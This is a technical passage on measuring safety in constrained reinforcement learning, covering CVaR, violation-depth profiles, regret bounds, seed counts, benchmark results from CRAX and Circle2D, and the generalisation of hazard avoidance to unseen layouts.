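Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it averages the worst $1-\alpha$ of them:

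$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1} q_u\,du ,$$

where $q_u$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. At a level of 0.9, CVaR is the mean of the worst 10 episodes out of 100. For policy A this is still 20. For policy B, the worst 10 consist of five episodes at 305 and five at 5, so CVaR is 1,550 / 10 = 155. At a level of 0.95, only the five worst episodes count, and it is 305.

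CVaR is never lower than the mean, so a policy whose CVaR is within the limit also has a mean within it. However, a policy can have a mean within the limit and a CVaR far above it. If the worst tenth of episodes account for all the cost, a mean of 25 gives a CVaR of 250 at the 0.9 level, which is the maximum because costs cannot be negative. WCSAC, one of the baselines in the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues, also uses CVaR at this level in training. CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because, with 128 test episodes, it depends on only the worst 13 or so.

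CVaR reduces the bad episodes to one number. Milosevic and colleagues plot a whole curve, the violation-depth profile. Let $G_t$ be the total cost from the start of an episode up to and including step $t$. The profile is

$$\Omega_\pi(b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{G_t\ge b\}\Big].$$

For each depth $b$, $\Omega_\pi(b)$ counts the steps at which the accumulated cost has already reached $b$, giving later steps less weight. If every episode stopped at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, then $(1-\gamma)\,\Omega_\pi(b)$ would be the probability that the accumulated cost had reached $b$ by the time the episode stopped.

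Policies with the same expected discounted cost can carry very different risks. Suppose one policy has an 80% chance of incurring a discounted cost of 25 in an episode, another has a 10% chance of incurring 200, and both otherwise incur none. Each has an expected cost of 20. The second policy incurs no cost in 90% of episodes, compared with 20% for the first, but its costly episodes are eight times as severe. A curve of the probability that an episode's cost exceeds each level shows this difference, and the area under it is the expected cost.

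Milosevic and colleagues developed the profile to find out when their method would control the average cost. Their method reduces the weight of all later rewards after each violation, as if the episode might have ended there, instead of adding up costs. They prove that this weighting determines the average cost if the profile falls exponentially from its maximum possible height, $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also measured profiles for policies trained without a constraint, and those for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated runners with a speed limit, came closest to this shape.

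In a task where the Point robot pushes a box, only 11% of episodes had any violation, and the average discounted cost was 4.8. If both figures describe the same episodes, those with a violation had an average discounted cost of about 44. Milosevic and colleagues consider the profile inconclusive in this task because violations were so rare, but a low average can hide rare violations of this size.

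The profile discounts later costs, which limits its use as a safety score. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.99, step 500 has a weight of less than 0.01, so the profile would barely reflect hazards that a policy enters only in the second half of a 1,000-step episode. Plotting the share of test episodes whose undiscounted cost reaches each level would be simpler and would avoid this problem.

### What a test without violations can rule out

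Severe episodes may also be so rare that none occurs in the test. If each episode independently has a probability $p$ of being severe, the probability of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 128 episodes in CRAX, the bound is about 2.3%. Even a perfect test result therefore cannot exclude a severe episode about once in every 43. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 128 episodes has a 28% chance of finding nothing. With the 10 episodes that Milosevic and colleagues used for each humanoid checkpoint, the bound is 26%.

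Ten seeds with 128 episodes each give 1,280 episodes. If none of these has a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.23%, but this bound applies to the average rate over the ten policies. Someone who deploys one of them has only that policy's 128 episodes as evidence of its safety.

Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and one in a million takes about 3 million. CRAX reaches about a million steps per second on the Goal task, so in simulation 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take a few seconds and 3 million would take under an hour. A physical robot running at the Point robot's control interval of 0.008 seconds would need almost seven hours for the first test and about nine months for the second. The bound holds only if the test episodes come from the same distribution as the episodes after deployment.

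Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, check a policy without running test episodes. They define a small region of sensor readings around a state in which a wheeled robot collided with an obstacle, then calculate the fraction of this region in which the policy would choose the action that caused the collision. Formal verification software can calculate this fraction exactly by analysing the network, so it covers dangerous states that a test might never reach. This is too slow to repeat during training, so they estimate the fraction then by sampling points from the region, and use formal verification only on the trained policies.

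This check covers only the regions and forbidden actions that someone has specified or that the robot has encountered in training, and it does not measure how often the robot will enter those regions. A policy that chooses forbidden actions in 0.1% of a region can be less safe than one that does so in 5% of it, if the first passes through the region on every trip and the second never enters it. The fraction therefore complements an estimate of expected cost but cannot replace it.

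### How many training runs

Test episodes measure one policy, but researchers usually want to know how safe an algorithm's policies tend to be. This also depends on how much the policies differ between seeds. If the expected costs of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and the costs of a policy's episodes have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, then the average over $m$ seeds with $n$ episodes each has a standard error of

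$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}} .$$

With a between-seed standard deviation of $\sigma_s=8$, a within-seed standard deviation across episodes of $\sigma_e=30$, and three seeds with 128 episodes each, the standard error of the mean is 4.9. Raising the number of episodes per seed to 10,000 reduces it only to 4.6, but using ten seeds with 128 episodes each reduces it to 2.7.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty of final scores by training eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of each of the eight CRAX tasks. They calculated 95% confidence intervals and expressed half of each interval's width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost, this percentage was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. With these average uncertainties, the interval around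 a mean cost of 25 would run from 15 to 35 with three seeds and from 19.5 to 30.5 with five.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5% for the Point robot's Goal and Circle tasks, but still about 30% for three harder tasks. In the reaching and pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs differed. A researcher who stopped at three seeds would have had no sign that the narrow interval was misleading.

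The number of random seeds can change whether an algorithm is judged safe. P3O, an algorithm that raises its cost penalty while the cost limit is exceeded, has a published average cost on the reaching task of 25.4 over three seeds, which is above the limit, and 24.6 over ten, which is below it. Its average reward was 31.4 over three seeds and 98.6 over ten. Both results used the same listed settings and 500 million steps.

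The measured safety of a policy can depend on which code library implements the algorithm, and running more seeds cannot correct for this. Ji and colleagues compared implementations of the same algorithms in different libraries, using three seeds. In a Safety-Gymnasium Goal task with the Point robot, PPO-Lag's average cost was 1.50 times the limit in their own library and 0.77 times the limit in an older one. The version that exceeded the limit also earned less reward, so it had not simply traded safety for performance.

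## When one measure implies the other, and how often they disagree

If training and testing use the same layout generator, dynamics, cost and limit, then a run whose strong regret is exactly zero ends with a safe policy, because every policy in training met the limit, including the last. There is a small gap in this implication, because many algorithms update the policy once more after collecting their last batch of data, and so save a policy whose cost was never measured during training.

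Few runs have zero regret. With any other training record, the final policy's cost could be on either side of the limit.

### What low regret guarantees

Strong regret, the sum of all excesses over the limit, does constrain a policy drawn at random from training. If every one of the $K$ policies is equally likely to be drawn, the expected excess of the drawn policy is $R_{\text{strong}}(K)/K$. The earlier limit on the number of bad episodes then becomes a limit on the probability of drawing a bad policy:

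$$\Pr\big[J_C(\pi_k)\ge d+\epsilon\big]\le\frac{R_{\text{strong}}(K)}{K\,\epsilon}.$$

In the earlier example, with a limit of 25 and a strong regret of 5,000 after 10,000 episodes, the drawn policy has an expected excess of 0.5. If strong regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $K$, this excess and the probability above both shrink towards zero as training continues.

The last policy isn't drawn at random, so it can exceed the limit even when strong regret is sublinear. In a hypothetical run, the policy has a cost of 75 in every square-numbered episode (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and a cost of 25, equal to the limit, in all others. After 10,000 episodes, 100 have exceeded the limit by 50 each, so strong regret is 5,000. It grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, which is sublinear. But 10,000 is a square number, so a designer who stops there and keeps the last policy gets one with a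 cost of 75. Stopping one episode earlier would have given a policy that meets the limit. No real algorithm is designed to behave like this, but a regret bound doesn't exclude it.

A designer could deploy the random draw itself. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every intermediate policy. If a proof covers only weak regret, any policy the draw selects may still be far over the limit.

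### Why the last policy swings

Better tuning doesn't remove one cause of the swings in Lagrangian methods, as a small invented example shows. In each episode, a robot chooses between a short cut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 50, and a detour, with a reward and cost of 0. If the average cost per episode can be at most 25, the best policy takes the short cut half the time.

Under a fine of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the short cut is worth $1-50\lambda$. The robot should always take it if the fine is below 0.02 and never take it if the fine is above 0.02. At exactly 0.02 the two routes are worth the same, so every mixture of them is equally good, and nothing pushes the policy towards an even split. Instead, the policy drifts towards one route, the fine changes in response, and the policy drifts back.

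Adding a small bonus for randomness changes this. If the bonus is $\tau$ times the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices), the best probability of taking the short cut is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-50\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly as the fine rises. With $\tau=0.2$, a fine of 0.019 gives an expected cost of about 28, 0.020 gives exactly 25, and 0.021 gives about 22. The fine now has a policy to settle on. In larger problems the bonus also moves the policy away from the best one, so the proofs use a smaller bonus when they aim for higher accuracy.

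Müller and colleagues compared a standard Lagrangian-type algorithm with their own damped version, which includes such a bonus. They used a random test problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made its constraint conflict with its reward because there would otherwise be little oscillation. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. The standard algorithm still scored better on weak regret than the damped one, so anyone choosing between them by that measure would have picked the one that kept oscillating.

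### Guarantees for the last policy

Theorists have quickly improved the bounds on strong regret, but these bounds don't show whether the last policy is safe. Müller and colleagues' bound grows as $K^{0.93}$, so the guaranteed average excess falls only as $K^{-0.07}$, and halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reduced the growth to roughly $\sqrt K$, the best possible rate, in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. At that rate, halving the guaranteed average excess takes about four times as many episodes.

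Their algorithm sets the fine afresh in each episode instead of letting it accumulate. The fine is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and $(L+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $L$ is the episode length and $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints. The designer has to know $\rho$ in advance. For a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 25 and a policy that can avoid hazards altogether, the nonzero fine is about 40 per hazard step, while a step earns a reward of at most 1. The invented run whose bad episodes fall at the square numbers has a strong regret that grows as $\sqrt K$, so even the best possible rate doesn't rule out a bad last policy.

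A designer needs last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policy's excess goes to zero. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* obtains it from a stricter requirement, Uniform-PAC. With high probability, and for every $\epsilon>0$ at once, only a finite number of episodes may exceed the limit by more than $\epsilon$. The square-number run fails this requirement because its bad episodes never stop. An algorithm that meets it must eventually stop exceeding the limit by more than $\epsilon$, however small $\epsilon$ is, and it also has sublinear strong regret.

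Müller and colleagues remark that their proof also gives last-iterate convergence, although the Uniform-PAC paper lists their algorithm as lacking it. The two papers differ partly because Müller and colleagues choose the step size and the bonus for a planned number of episodes, whereas the Uniform-PAC algorithm keeps reducing both and has no planned end.

Convergence can be very slow. Lu and colleagues compare methods by the number of policy-gradient evaluations they need to bring the last policy's reward shortfall and constraint violation within $\epsilon$. For the method of Müller and colleagues, this number grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many evaluations. Lu and colleagues' best simple method needs about $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. Earlier methods with faster rates relied on extra assumptions, such as a starting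 distribution that covers every state. Lu and colleagues also extend their guarantee to policies built on fixed linear features, but none of these proofs covers a neural network like Point's.

### Learning without any violations

If an algorithm never violated the constraint, the two measures would agree, at least on whether a run was safe. This is impossible without prior knowledge, because an agent has to enter some hazards to learn about them.

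*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* removes the obstacle by assuming that the designer already has a policy strictly within the limit and knows by how much. The paper's example is a race car that never leaves the track but may be very slow. The algorithm runs this policy many times to learn about the environment before it starts to explore, though it still allows some violations. The Uniform-PAC paper lists two algorithms based on linear programming that reduce strong violation to zero. Neither has a proof that its policies converge to the best safe one, so the last policy should be safe but may earn less reward than that one.

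*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) instead assumes that an expert can supply a small, correct model of only the features of the environment that affect safety. For a delivery robot, this might model how the battery drains but not where the parcels are. The algorithm uses this model to restrict itself to policies that satisfy the constraint, learns about everything else by acting, and moves from a conservative policy to a greedier one as its knowledge grows. Every policy it runs is safe, including the final one. But this guarantee depends on the expert's model being correct, and nobody has supplied such a model for a robot that learns about hazards through lidar and a cost signal.

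### Reckless learning, safe result

In the other direction, there is no implication for a single run, as method A showed in the earlier example. The general version of the algorithm by Lu and colleagues explicitly separates the policies it runs while searching for the right fine from the policy it delivers. Once it has found the fine, it discards the earlier policies, returns to the initial policy, and trains that one with the fine held fixed.

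On the hardest level of four CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues first trained a policy with PPO, which ignores cost, and then continued training it with a constrained algorithm for the second half of the 500 million steps. On the Pathway walking task, this worked better than constrained training from the start, which had produced overly cautious policies that stayed well below the cost limit. On the reaching task, every constrained method except FOCOPS ended over the limit. On Point Goal, the approach brought no improvement. Unsafe early training can therefore lead to a safe and more useful policy, but the second phase has to correct the unsafe behavior learned in the first, and sometimes it fails.

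### Training and final safety in CRAX

In the main CRAX experiments, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms, plus PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps and ten seeds for each combination. An algorithm won if it had the highest reward among those with a final cost below 25. P3O won 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, FOCOPS 6 and CRPO 3. PPO-Lag won only 2 but was safe in 23, the most of any method, while P3O was safe in 17.

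They report cumulative overshoot, the average excess over the limit during training, for only four of these algorithms and only at Level 1, the easiest level. One of the four, PPOPID, is PPO-Lag with the damped penalty of Stooke and colleagues. The table lists what they report about training next to the final costs.

| Level 1 task | Overshoot in training | PPO-Lag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
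| Point Goal | P3O highest | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Reacher Reach | P3O highest | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Spider Lift | P3O highest | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Point Push | All four over, P3O highest | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Humanoid Velocity | All but FOCOPS over, P3O highest | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 |
| Point Circle | All four over, P3O not highest | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
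| Walker Pathway | None over | 16.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid Height | None over | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

Humanoid Velocity, in which a humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit, is the clearest case of disagreement. P3O's overshoot was more than 1, meaning its cost averaged more than 25 above the limit over training, but its final cost was 19.3, which is within the limit. PPO-Lag and PPOPID also exceeded the limit during training and finished well within it. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it earned a reward of only 228, against more than 2,400 for each of the Lagrangian methods, so it stayed safe mostly by failing to run. CRPO and Sauté finished above the limit, at 29.0 and 480.5, and neither has a published overshoot.

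On Point Push, Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity, an algorithm exceeded the limit during training in eleven cases. Seven of those cases ended with an average cost under 25. Rejecting every algorithm that exceeded the limit during training would have excluded those seven too.

Even so, the two measures often agree about which algorithm is the worst. Tomilin and colleagues write that P3O had the highest overshoot on every task except Point Circle, but on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height no algorithm exceeded the limit, so all of them tied at zero. On four of the remaining five tasks, P3O also had the highest or joint highest final cost, though the final costs on Point Goal and Reacher Reach are too close for this to mean much. Across all Level 1 tasks, P3O was also the least often safe of the four algorithms at the end of training.

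P3O's wins are therefore weak evidence that reckless learning helps. A win depends on reward as well as safety, and P3O tended to learn fast. Its average reward efficiency, which measures how early in training an algorithm earns its reward, was the best of the four. Six of its eight wins came at Levels 2 and 3, for which no overshoot figures are available. It won one of these, on the hardest version of Spider Lift, with a reward of 0.1. The other algorithms that ended within the limit there earned about zero, while PPO earned 15.6 but ended far over the limit. One of P3O's two Level 1 wins was on Walker Pathway, where it never exceeded the limit.

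A comparison of PPO-Lag with PPOPID is more useful, because the two algorithms differ mainly in how they adjust the fine. On two tasks, neither algorithm overshot the limit. On the other six, PPOPID always overshot less, but its final cost was lower than PPO-Lag's on two, higher on three and equal on one. PPOPID's damping of the fine made training safer without consistently lowering the final policy's cost, as one would expect of algorithms that aim for a cost limit rather than the lowest possible cost.

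### Cost rate and final cost in the EMCC experiments

Eckel and colleagues report both a training score and a final score for every algorithm, so their results show how often the two disagree. They ran five algorithms with three seeds each on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on four levels of Circle2D, their small environment in which an agent tries to approach the centre of a forbidden circle. TRPO-Lag and CPO learn only from fresh data, while SAC-Lag, SAC-LB and WCSAC reuse stored experience. SAC-LB replaces the Lagrangian penalty with a barrier penalty that grows steeply near the limit. Each cell below gives the cost rate over training, followed by the average cost of the final policy.

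| Task (limit) | TRPO-Lag | CPO | SAC-Lag | SAC-LB | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-0 (5) | 0.11 / 11.61 | 0.09 / 19.58 | 0.11 / 0 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.08 / 1.65 |
| Circle2D-1 (5) | 0.24 / 9.39 | 0.12 / 6.98 | 0.20 / 3.32 | 0.11 / 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.33 |
| Circle2D-2 (5) | 0.21 / 9.00 | 0.12 / 4.94 | 0.20 / 6.32 | 0.11 / 0 | 0.16 / 3.49 |
| Circle2D-3 (5) | 0.21 / 9.00 | 0.11 / 8.28 | 0.19 / 6.29 | 0.11 / 0 | 0.11 / 0.01 |
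| Point Circle (25) | 0.17 / 74.73 | 0.05 / 13.23 | 0.33 / 182.4 | 0.24 / 119.53 | 0.18 / 92.67 |
| Point Goal (25) | 0.05 / 27.07 | 0.01 / 42.6 | 0.06 / 57.07 | 0.06 / 64.6 | 0.16 / 42.03 |
| Hopper Velocity (25) | 0.17 / 15.1 | 0.12 / 18.73 | 0.72 / 264.93 | 0.73 / 369.33 | 0.19 / 74.60 |

Five algorithms make ten pairs per task, or 70 pairs across the seven tasks. Seven pairs are tied on one of the two measures. In 51 of the other 63 (81%), the algorithm with the lower cost rate also had the lower final cost. The rankings by cost rate and final cost are identical on Point Circle and differ by a single swap on Hopper Velocity, Circle2D-1 and Circle2D-2. Most of the disagreement comes from Circle2D-0 and Point Goal.

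The count needs some caution because pairs that share an algorithm aren't independent, there are only three seeds, and each final score on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks comes from only 10 test episodes. For SAC-Lag and WCSAC on Circle2D-2, Eckel and colleagues found that some runs ignored the forbidden zone and others avoided it completely, so the averages aren't typical of either kind of run.

Cost rate was a much less reliable guide to whether the final policy met the limit. A Circle2D episode has 50 steps and a cost limit of 5, so training met the limit on average if the cost rate was at most 0.1. In 9 of the 20 Circle2D results, either training or the final policy met the limit, but not both. In eight of those nine, the algorithm exceeded the limit on average during training but met it at the end. Early mistakes raise the average for the whole run, even when the algorithm later learns to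 avoid them.

The ninth, CPO on Circle2D-0, is the more worrying kind. CPO was within the limit on average in training, but its final policies had a cost of 19.58, nearly four times the limit. CPO on Point Goal is similar. Its cost rate of 0.01 in training amounts to about 10 hazard steps per 1,000-step episode, but its final policies averaged 42.6. They also earned a slightly negative reward, so they had learned little about reaching goals. The worst half of the test episodes had an average cost of 85.2, exactly twice the overall average, so the other half had no cost. A few long stays inside hazards accounted for all of the cost, and a larger test might have given a quite different average.

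EMCC, which scores the longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps, did worse as a guide to the final policy. On Circle2D-3, its values for the last third of training ranked the five algorithms in exactly the reverse order of their final costs. TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC, 0.19, and the highest final cost, while SAC-LB had the highest EMCC, 0.56, and a final cost of zero. TRPO-Lag had settled on a short route through the forbidden zone, whereas SAC-LB was still exploring the zone's edge. The reversal may also be partly due to how the metric treats algorithms that collect one trajectory at a time. Eckel and colleagues proposed EMCC to describe danger during learning and stress that final cost is a poor measure of that danger. Their results support this and also show that EMCC does not reliably indicate final cost.

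### Which measure matters

Researchers who disagree about which measure to use mostly have different settings in mind. Ray and colleagues hold that learning itself must be safe because they expect agents to learn in settings where mistakes have real consequences. Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022), another suite of simulated tasks, does not cover safety during training, which is reasonable for policies that learn only in a simulator.

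*AlwaysSafe* aims for safety during both training and deployment, so designers who can supply the model it needs don't have to choose between them. For other designers, the results from CRAX and Circle2D suggest that a training record can help identify the riskier algorithms, but that only testing the final policy can show whether it meets the limit.

Evan Hubinger questioned the division between learning and use in *Safe Exploration and Corrigibility* (2019). Older algorithms explore by adding random actions from outside the policy, and an engineer can switch off this randomness after training. In many newer algorithms, a single policy learns both to explore and to do the task. If exploration is part of the policy, an agent that explores dangerously has a dangerous policy, and safe exploration is no longer a separate problem.

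The CRAX algorithms partly fit this description. Their networks set how random the robot's actions are, and training rewards them for keeping some randomness. But P3O's violations on Humanoid Velocity came from earlier versions of its policy, with different parameters, and the final version met the limit. Even if every policy in a run explores, the early ones may not show how safe the last one is. The argument also doesn't cover the purely random steps at the start of training in Eckel and colleagues' replay-based algorithms, though these made up only 0.5% of training on Safety-Gymnasium.

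Hubinger was concerned with more capable agents, which would explore because they expect to learn something useful. Such a robot might test whether the floor of an unfamiliar room is slippery before speeding up. The standard policies in CRAX and in the EMCC experiments can't do this because their networks have no memory, so they can't use at step 500 what happened at step 10. An agent with memory could keep exploring after engineers freeze its parameters. Its exploratory mistakes would then also appear in the final-policy test, if the test episodes were unfamiliar enough to give it a reason to explore.

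## Hazard avoidance in unseen layouts

A policy can meet its cost limit in thousands of layouts that it never encountered in training and still drive through hazards in a room that someone has arranged differently. How much a good test result proves depends on where the test layouts come from. Researchers have used or proposed three kinds of test:

- Fresh-layout test: the agent trains on a new layout in every episode, and the test draws more layouts from the same generator.
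- Fixed-set test: the agent trains on a limited, fixed set of layouts, and the test draws new ones from the same generator.
- New-generator test: the test draws its layouts from a different generator, which might put the hazards closer together or in another part of the room.

### What Safety Gym's scores cover

Safety Gym's final-policy score measures performance in layouts the policy has not seen before. The generator built by Ray and colleagues makes a new layout for every episode by sampling positions from a continuous range, so layouts practically never repeat.

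Each training episode also uses a new layout, so the episode's cost measures the agent's performance in a layout it has not yet learned from, including the effects of exploration. If a run's cost settles at 20 late in training, that is the cost in layouts the agent had never encountered. This would not be true if the layouts repeated.

Neither score covers the other two tests. Ray and colleagues did not split their layouts into training and test sets, although they note that their software makes this easy.

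A good fresh-layout score limits the cost under a new generator only if the two generators produce nearly the same layouts. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of layouts in training and $\mu'$ the distribution in the test. The total variation distance $\delta(\mu,\mu')$ is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no layouts in common. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and episodes of $T$ steps,

$$J_C^{\mu'}(\pi)\ \le\ J_C^{\mu}(\pi)+T\,\delta(\mu,\mu').$$

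Suppose the Point robot has an average cost of 20 per 1,000-step episode in training, and the new generator produces familiar layouts 95% of the time and unfamiliar ones 5% of the time. The distance is 0.05, so the average cost under the new generator is at most 70. If the robot spends every step of the unfamiliar episodes inside hazards, its average cost nearly reaches that bound, at 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69. A policy that met a limit of 25 in training could therefore far exceed it because of one episode in 20.

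Ray and colleagues suggest an experiment close to a new-generator test, in which an agent trains on Level 1 of a task and then moves to the denser Level 2. They propose it as a test of how quickly an agent adapts to different safety requirements, and the requirements do change in two of the three tasks. Level 1 of the Goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, while Level 2 penalises contact with vases. The Push task does the same with pillars, so a policy trained on Level 1 of either task has had no reason to avoid these objects. The Button task keeps the same kinds of hazard and adds more of them.

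Even in the Button task, a policy could incur a higher cost at Level 2 because the more crowded floor leaves less room to avoid hazards, not because it failed to recognise them. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained at Level 2 under the same limit.

### Perfect in training, lava in new grids

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) ran an early fixed-set test in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their first environments were 5×5 grids, each with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping on the lava. The episode ended when the agent reached either cell or after 50 steps. In a new layout, they regard running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. The lava penalty is part of the reward rather than a separate cost with a limit, so this is not a constrained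 problem, but the share of test layouts that end in lava is still a safety score for the final policy.

The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimated the value of each action from image pixels and, in tests, took the action with the highest estimate. Each agent trained for a million episodes on a fixed set of up to 1,000 layouts. Even with the largest set, it went through each layout about 1,000 times, whereas a Safety Gym agent sees each layout once.

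Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still entered lava in new ones. The standard DQN entered lava even after training on 1,000 layouts. When agents failed to reach the goal, they often walked into lava instead of wandering until time ran out.

Poor visibility does not explain these failures. The task had two versions, one in which the agent saw the whole grid and one in which it uncovered the map through a 3×3 window as it moved. Agents solved more of the new layouts when they saw the whole grid, but the share of catastrophes was similar in both versions. Even the 3×3 window includes every cell next to the agent, so the lava was in view before the agent stepped on it.

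Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies, including an ensemble that averages the value estimates of nine networks with different random starting parameters. In one unseen layout, moving left led into lava. One network gave that move its highest value, but the average was highest for a safer move.

Another remedy was a blocker, a type of safety filter. During training, the experimenters recorded every state and action and whether the agent had entered the lava. They trained a classifier on these records to predict which moves would be catastrophic. In tests, the blocker rejected any move whose predicted probability of catastrophe was above a threshold, then checked the agent's next choice. If it rejected every move, the episode ended.

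Both remedies significantly reduced catastrophes in new layouts, including when the agent had only a few training layouts. With more than 100 training layouts, however, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard DQN. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker may have rejected too many safe moves.

Training on more layouts can also help. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, whose agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues measured task success rather than safety, but an agent that reaches the goal in every new grid has also avoided anything that would end the episode early.

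### A fatal jump several steps before the lava

The second set of experiments used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels.

Agents that performed perfectly on a small set of levels were again not always safe in new ones. This time, ensembles of five agents did not help significantly, whether the agents voted on each action or averaged their preferences, though there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Agents trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did worse than the standard agents. These experiments did not include a blocker.

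Kenton and colleagues suspect the reason is the delay between a mistake and its result. In the grid, the agent enters the lava on the same step as the wrong move. In CoinRun, the agent cannot steer in mid-air and may land in lava about five steps after it jumps, according to a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group where most of the work took place. Recognising lava only at close range is therefore too late, and the agent has to connect lava in the distance with the jump it is about to make.

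Another possible reason, according to OATML, is that an ensemble may switch between its members' plans from one step to the next, which can spoil a jump that depends on built-up speed. This problem doesn't arise in the grid, where the agent has no momentum.

The rewards may also have contributed. In CoinRun the agent lost 5 points whether it ran out of time or fell into lava, so apart from any discounting of later penalties, falling into lava was no worse in training than standing still for 1,000 steps. In the grid, running out of time was not penalized.

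Kenton and colleagues then tested whether an ensemble could warn a person of a coming catastrophe. Each of the five agents estimates how much reward it will earn from the current state. If the estimates have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the warning score is

$$U=a\,m+b\,\sigma,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights that the experimenter chooses. On 1,000 new levels, the standard deviation improved warnings one step ahead for agents with 10 training levels. It helped less for warnings ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. Warnings one step ahead were also much more accurate than warnings ten steps ahead, which supports the explanation based on delay. But one step before landing, the agent is already in the air. A person who answers the warning can help only with some control that the agent lacks, such as a way to stop the game.

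### Hazard features, memorised routes and misleading cues

A policy with no violations in its training layouts may have learned to recognise hazards, or it may have learned behaviour that only works in those layouts.

A policy that has learned hazard features responds to whatever marks a hazard, such as a red cell or a high lidar reading, wherever the hazard is. It should remain safe in new layouts as long as hazards look the same and there is a way round them.

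If the agent has memorised routes, it has learned which moves worked in each layout as a whole. A DQN that has seen the same 1,000 images about 1,000 times each could store a response to each image without treating the red cell as special. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a related problem with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that keeps a table of values for each state and action and a model of what each action does. When someone moves a fixed obstacle, Dyna-Q needs many training steps to update its model, and until then it often follows a suboptimal policy. In a grid where the state is just the robot's position, the table ties everything about an obstacle to a particular cell and doesn't describe what obstacles look like, so the robot can't apply what it has learned to an obstacle in another cell.

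A policy can also follow a cue that coincided with safety in training. For example, if a layout generator never put hazards within half a metre of the wall, a policy that stayed close to the wall would have no violations in any generated layout, even if it ignored its hazard lidar. The cost signal could not correct this, because keeping to the wall and recognising hazards would both produce zero cost. If a new layout had hazards along the wall, the robot would drive through them.

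The table shows the cost we would expect from each kind of policy.

| What the policy learned | Training layouts | New layouts, same generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard features | Low | Low | Low, if hazards look the same and leave a way round |
| Memorised routes | Low | Often high | Often high |
| A cue that coincided with safety | Low | Low, if the cue holds in every layout | High, if the cue no longer holds |

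Testing an agent on new layouts from the same generator can reveal that it memorised routes, but not that it relies on a cue that holds in every layout the generator produces. To detect that reliance, the experimenter has to change the generator.

The lava deaths in the grid show that the agents had not reliably learned hazard features, but not what they had learned instead. The agents may have memorised routes or relied on an accidental cue. For example, lava might happen to lie left of the goal in nine of ten training grids, even though the generator is not biased towards that side. A network may also combine hazard features, memorised routes and accidental cues, and respond to lava in some positions but not in others.

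### Training near the centre and testing near the edge

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many tests on unseen layouts are easier than they look. Suppose an agent trains with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and is then tested with goals on the white squares. Every test goal is new, but each lies between goals the agent has already practised reaching, so the agent can succeed by combining routes it already knows.

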